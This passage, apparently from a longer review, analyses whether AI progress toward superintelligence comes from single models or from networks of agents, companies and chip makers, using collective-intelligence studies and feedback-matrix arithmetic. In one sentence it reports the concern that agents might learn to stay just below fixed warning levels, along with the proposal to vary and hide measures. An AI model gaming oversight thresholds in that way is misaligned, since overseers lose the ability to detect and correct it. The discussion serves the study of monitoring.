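The history is good evidence that organisation can greatly increase what people achieve, but weaker evidence that AI must improve in the same way. People had to rely on organisation partly because nobody could copy or enlarge a brain, and developers can do both with a model. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe four routes to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of AI, recursive improvement and groups of agents. The view that these routes can operate at the same time is easier to defend than a prediction that rules out a single system.

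### Many dimensions and many owners

Evans and colleagues combine two theses. The *many-dimensions thesis* is that intelligence consists of abilities that no single number can summarise. The *group thesis* is that intelligence belongs to groups rather than individuals. Either could be true without the other, since a single model could have many unrelated abilities, and a group could have one general ability that affects everything it does.

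*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) supports the many-dimensions thesis by examining definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Another proposed test is turning $100,000 into $1 million within months, and a third is making coffee in an unfamiliar home. A system could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choosing between the tests means deciding which abilities are worth having. That choice cannot be made statistically, and a common factor in test scores can have several causes, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own index.

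This is a strong objection to an unqualified claim that "intelligence" is exploding, but a much weaker one to a claim about algorithmic efficiency, which does not depend on a definition of intelligence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report an objection from disability advocates that standardised intelligence tests ignore how people perform in a broader social context. Someone who does a job well with ordinary support might do badly in an examination room. Tests of AI models can also treat ability as a property of the individual alone when they remove the colleagues and tools a model would normally work with.

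Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, question the idea of the individual. The definition behind Hutter's measure assumes an agent with a clear boundary and a fixed goal, in an environment that exists independently of it. Weinbaum and Veitas think this leaves out how the boundary and the goal arise. It also handles other intelligent agents badly, because two agents may form their goals in response to each other. They propose that intelligence is the process by which agents and their goals take shape, so it begins with forming a problem rather than solving one.

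Their criticism fits some of the evidence from AI research, in which agents have been much better at raising a given score than at deciding what to investigate. But Weinbaum and Veitas give no procedure for comparing two systems, and they accept that nobody can ever speak clearly about open-ended intelligence. Their theory is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a measure than for replacing it.

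### A general factor in human groups

The best-known evidence for the group thesis comes from a 2010 *Science* paper by Anita Woolley and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite. Woolley's team put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and in the first of the paper's two studies a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation.

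The researchers called this factor collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and when no one dominated the conversation.

Later studies disagree about how much of a group's general intelligence comes from the group itself rather than from its members' own abilities. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that members' own IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences in intelligence between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups in 2021 and found the factor again. In their analysis, how members worked together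 mattered more than how skilled they were.

Even if Riedl and Woolley are right, their result supports only one of the two pluralist theses, the group thesis. It counts against the many-dimensions thesis, because a general factor means that one number summarises much of what a group can do. The result also concerns small groups of people working together briefly, and thousands of copies of a model differ from such groups in ways that could make teamwork either easier or less useful.

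### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also find evidence of social intelligence inside single models. Two of them, working with other researchers, studied what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write while working through a problem. The text often resembled a conversation among people with different points of view, who asked questions, disagreed, checked one another and settled on an answer. The researchers call this a "society of thought".

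A model might write in this conversational style without benefiting from it, so the researchers tested its effect by prompting and strengthening the behaviour. They concluded that it caused part of the models' advantage on hard problems. In other experiments, they trained ordinary models with rewards only for correct answers, and the models still became more conversational.

These experiments are good evidence that debate can improve reasoning, but poor evidence that intelligence needs more than one system, because a single set of weights produced every voice. The models had also learned from text in which people reason by arguing, so conversation was already a method available to them. The results suggest that a model can supply its own critics, so they could also support the view that one model will contain the entire self-improvement loop.

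### Drawing a boundary around the self

When Claude helps an engineer speed up training code, the company uses the code to train the next Claude. A chip maker may use that model to design a better chip, and the AI company may buy the chip for its next training run. The "self" that improves depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

| Boundary | What improves inside it | Important inputs from outside |
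|---|---|---|
| One model | Its weights or the code around it | Researchers, other models, chips |
| One AI company | Models, tools and research methods | Chips, published ideas, money |
| AI companies and chip makers | Models, chips and the tools for designing both | Electricity, materials, customers |
| The whole economy | Nearly everything people produce | Natural resources |

A wider boundary includes more feedback, but it also makes recursion less remarkable, because people across the economy have used better tools to make better tools for centuries. The process counts as recursive self-improvement in AI only if some of the gain comes through what AI systems can do.

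Burtsev's unit of analysis is the whole system that researches and develops AI, including its people. He distinguishes the help a better model could give to research from the share of that help that reaches the next model, and calls that share *operational closure*. Suppose a new model finds changes that would cut training costs by 10 percent if the company used them all. Staff have time to test only half, and some of those fail at full scale, so the next training run costs 3 percent less and operational closure is about 0.3.

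A company where people check every change quickly and well can have higher closure than a fully autonomous system whose changes keep failing their tests. Removing people from the process could therefore weaken the loop.

### When a network accelerates

A single loop accelerates when its total feedback exceeds one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. In the model, higher output also funds more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

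We list every effect in a square table, or matrix. For the condition to hold, the matrix's largest eigenvalue must exceed one. An eigenvalue is the number by which the matrix multiplies a mix of improvements when it leaves the proportions of the mix unchanged.

Suppose A is the efficiency of an AI company's algorithms and B is the efficiency of a chip maker's designs. The effects already account for ideas getting harder to find.

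| | From 1% more efficiency in A | From 1% more efficiency in B |
|---|---|---|
| New improvements per year in A | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| New improvements per year in B | +0.4% | +0.7% |

If A doubles while B stays the same, the AI company makes 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as many improvements a year. But the total it adds to has doubled, so its growth rate falls by 24 percent. If B doubles while A stays the same, the chip maker's growth rate falls by 19 percent, so neither company would accelerate alone.

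If A and B both double, the AI company makes 2^(0.6 + 0.5), or 2.14, times as many improvements a year, and so does the chip maker. Both growth rates rise by about 7 percent. An equal improvement in A and B comes back 1.1 times as large, which makes 1.1 an eigenvalue. It is also the largest one:

largest eigenvalue = 0.65 + √(0.05² + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.1.

Here 0.65 is the average of the two own effects and 0.05 is half the difference between them. The own effects fall short of one by 0.4 and 0.3. The pair accelerates because the product of the cross effects, 0.20, is greater than the product of these shortfalls, 0.12. If both cross effects were 0.3, their product would be 0.09 and progress would slow. If the chip maker helped the AI company but got nothing back, then however much help it gave, the product would be zero.

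Burtsev uses a similar matrix to follow gains between organisations from one development cycle to the next. In this example, we can follow an extra 1 percent gain in A.

| Cycle | Effect on A, connected to B | Effect on B | Effect on A without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 0.59% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.13% |
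| 5 | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.08% |

Testing the AI company without the chip maker's improvements would show the gain fading. Testing the two together could also mislead if the test ended after two cycles, because the effect on the AI company shrinks before it grows.

Historical data can cause the opposite mistake. If A and B have always improved together, the AI company's own feedback will appear to be 1.1 in its records when it is really 0.6. Someone might then conclude that the company could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

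In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. As in other models of this kind, infinite growth cannot be a literal forecast, but the result still shows that modest automation outside software might matter a good deal. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the model as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

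Burtsev compares how long invented networks take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, each defined as a capability threshold. In an open network, three organisations share improvements freely, though each is below the point of self-amplification on its own. The first of them makes the transition in 2.8 years. In a network of closed laboratories, the leader is exactly at that point on its own but shares little, and the transition takes 6.1 years even though the laboratories put in more effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not evidence that openness would have this effect in practice. Nobody has measured the cross effects between real AI companies and chip makers.

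### A loop inside one company

A network can accelerate even if none of its members does so alone, but acceleration may not require a network. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a software loop that could run inside one company, so its first priority for policymakers is to find out how far frontier companies have automated their research.

The network condition is compatible with this. If a company's own effect is 1.05, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1.05 whatever happens elsewhere, because helpful connections can only raise it. Eth and Davidson's argument for a software explosion concerns a company's own effect, since they hold the stock of chips fixed. The evidence from Anthropic does not establish how large that effect is, because nobody outside the company knows how much extra research compute Anthropic obtained while progress was speeding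 up.

Whether an explosion is "local" in Yudkowsky's sense also depends on ownership. If the AI company in the example bought the chip maker, the feedback between them, with its eigenvalue of 1.1, would take place inside one company, even though no machine or researcher had changed. A local explosion could therefore still depend on many different systems, as long as one organisation controlled them.

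Copies of a model make the boundary harder to draw. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, a company could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one base model may have fewer conflicting aims than people do and can exchange far more information.

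Whether to count copies of a model as one system or many depends on the question. Copies working on different experiments have different information, so they can divide up research like a team. But they all have the same weights, and a company that trains a better version can replace them all at once. In a feedback matrix, it makes sense to count parts separately when they can improve separately. Ten thousand copies of one model would then count as one part, and the chips they run on as another.

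### What teamwork adds

A group does not automatically do better than its members. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) uses simulated agents to study whether a group can do better or worse than its best member. The simulations vary how agents vote and how they divide up problems.

A simple majority vote illustrates both possibilities. Three agents that are each right 60 percent of the time will reach the right answer about 65 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, voting leaves them at 60 percent. If one agent is right 80 percent of the time and the other two 55 percent, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member.

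Specialisation can help more than voting. Suppose one agent solves 90 percent of programming problems and 50 percent of biology problems, while another solves 50 percent of programming problems and 90 percent of biology problems. On an equal mixture, each alone solves 70 percent. Sending every problem to the stronger agent raises this to 90 percent, but requires identifying which agent is stronger on each problem.

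The most striking recent result from an agent team is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), which is equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a century. Genewein and colleagues include the proof among the expensive AI work that may become cheap. It shows that a very large team can produce a major result quickly, but not how much the teamwork added, since nobody has published a run in which one agent had the same total computing budget.

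The membership of this team is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, December 2025) made a more controlled comparison between single agents and four kinds of team, using similar budgets, and found mixed results. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at once, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. The models tested are now old, but the difference between the tasks is likely to matter for newer ones too. AI research includes both kinds of work, because a company can run many experiments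 at once but often needs their results before it can choose the next ones.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines how limits on parallel research affect the feedback loop. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers working at once, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

Communication is one reason for such losses. If all 10,000 agents had to talk to one another, they would form about 50 million pairs. A coordinator that talked to each agent directly would need only 10,000 connections, which is why Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers of management than human ones. But every agent would then depend on the coordinator's judgement, so a bad choice of research direction could waste the whole team's work.

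### What a group-level measure would need

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that any combination of agents can complete and look for sudden jumps. They would also map which agents work together, since a stable cluster of agents that communicate heavily might be turning into the core of a more capable system.

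Such a map would be hard to maintain, because agents can copy themselves, create helpers or disappear when a task ends. Agents might also learn to stay just below fixed warning levels, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the measures and keeping some of them secret.

A fair test would also give the group and its best member the same total budget. If ten agents spend $100 each, the best one should have $1,000 to spend when it works alone. Both budgets should include the cost of any human help. Otherwise, the group may score higher only because it spent more.

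Burtsev defines capability by the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. If two equally important tasks each used to cost $1,000 and now cost $500 and $125, their costs have fallen twofold and eightfold, so the average improvement on a logarithmic scale is fourfold. This measure suits intelligence spread over many systems because the calculation is the same whether a model, a company or a network of companies does the work.

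Measuring what a group can do together doesn't show whether its members improve one another. That requires measuring the effects in the feedback matrix, which are each member's effects on itself and on every other member. Ten organisations have 100 such effects, and testing each organisation alone could reveal at most the ten effects that organisations have on themselves.

An AI company and a chip maker could start by measuring the four effects between them. They could extend the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose, giving a new model early to some research teams and some chip-design teams, and staggering access to a new generation of chips in the same way. Researchers would then compare the progress of teams with and without each improvement. The effects on chip design would be the slowest to measure, because a new chip takes years to develop and the AI company would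 release several models in the meantime.
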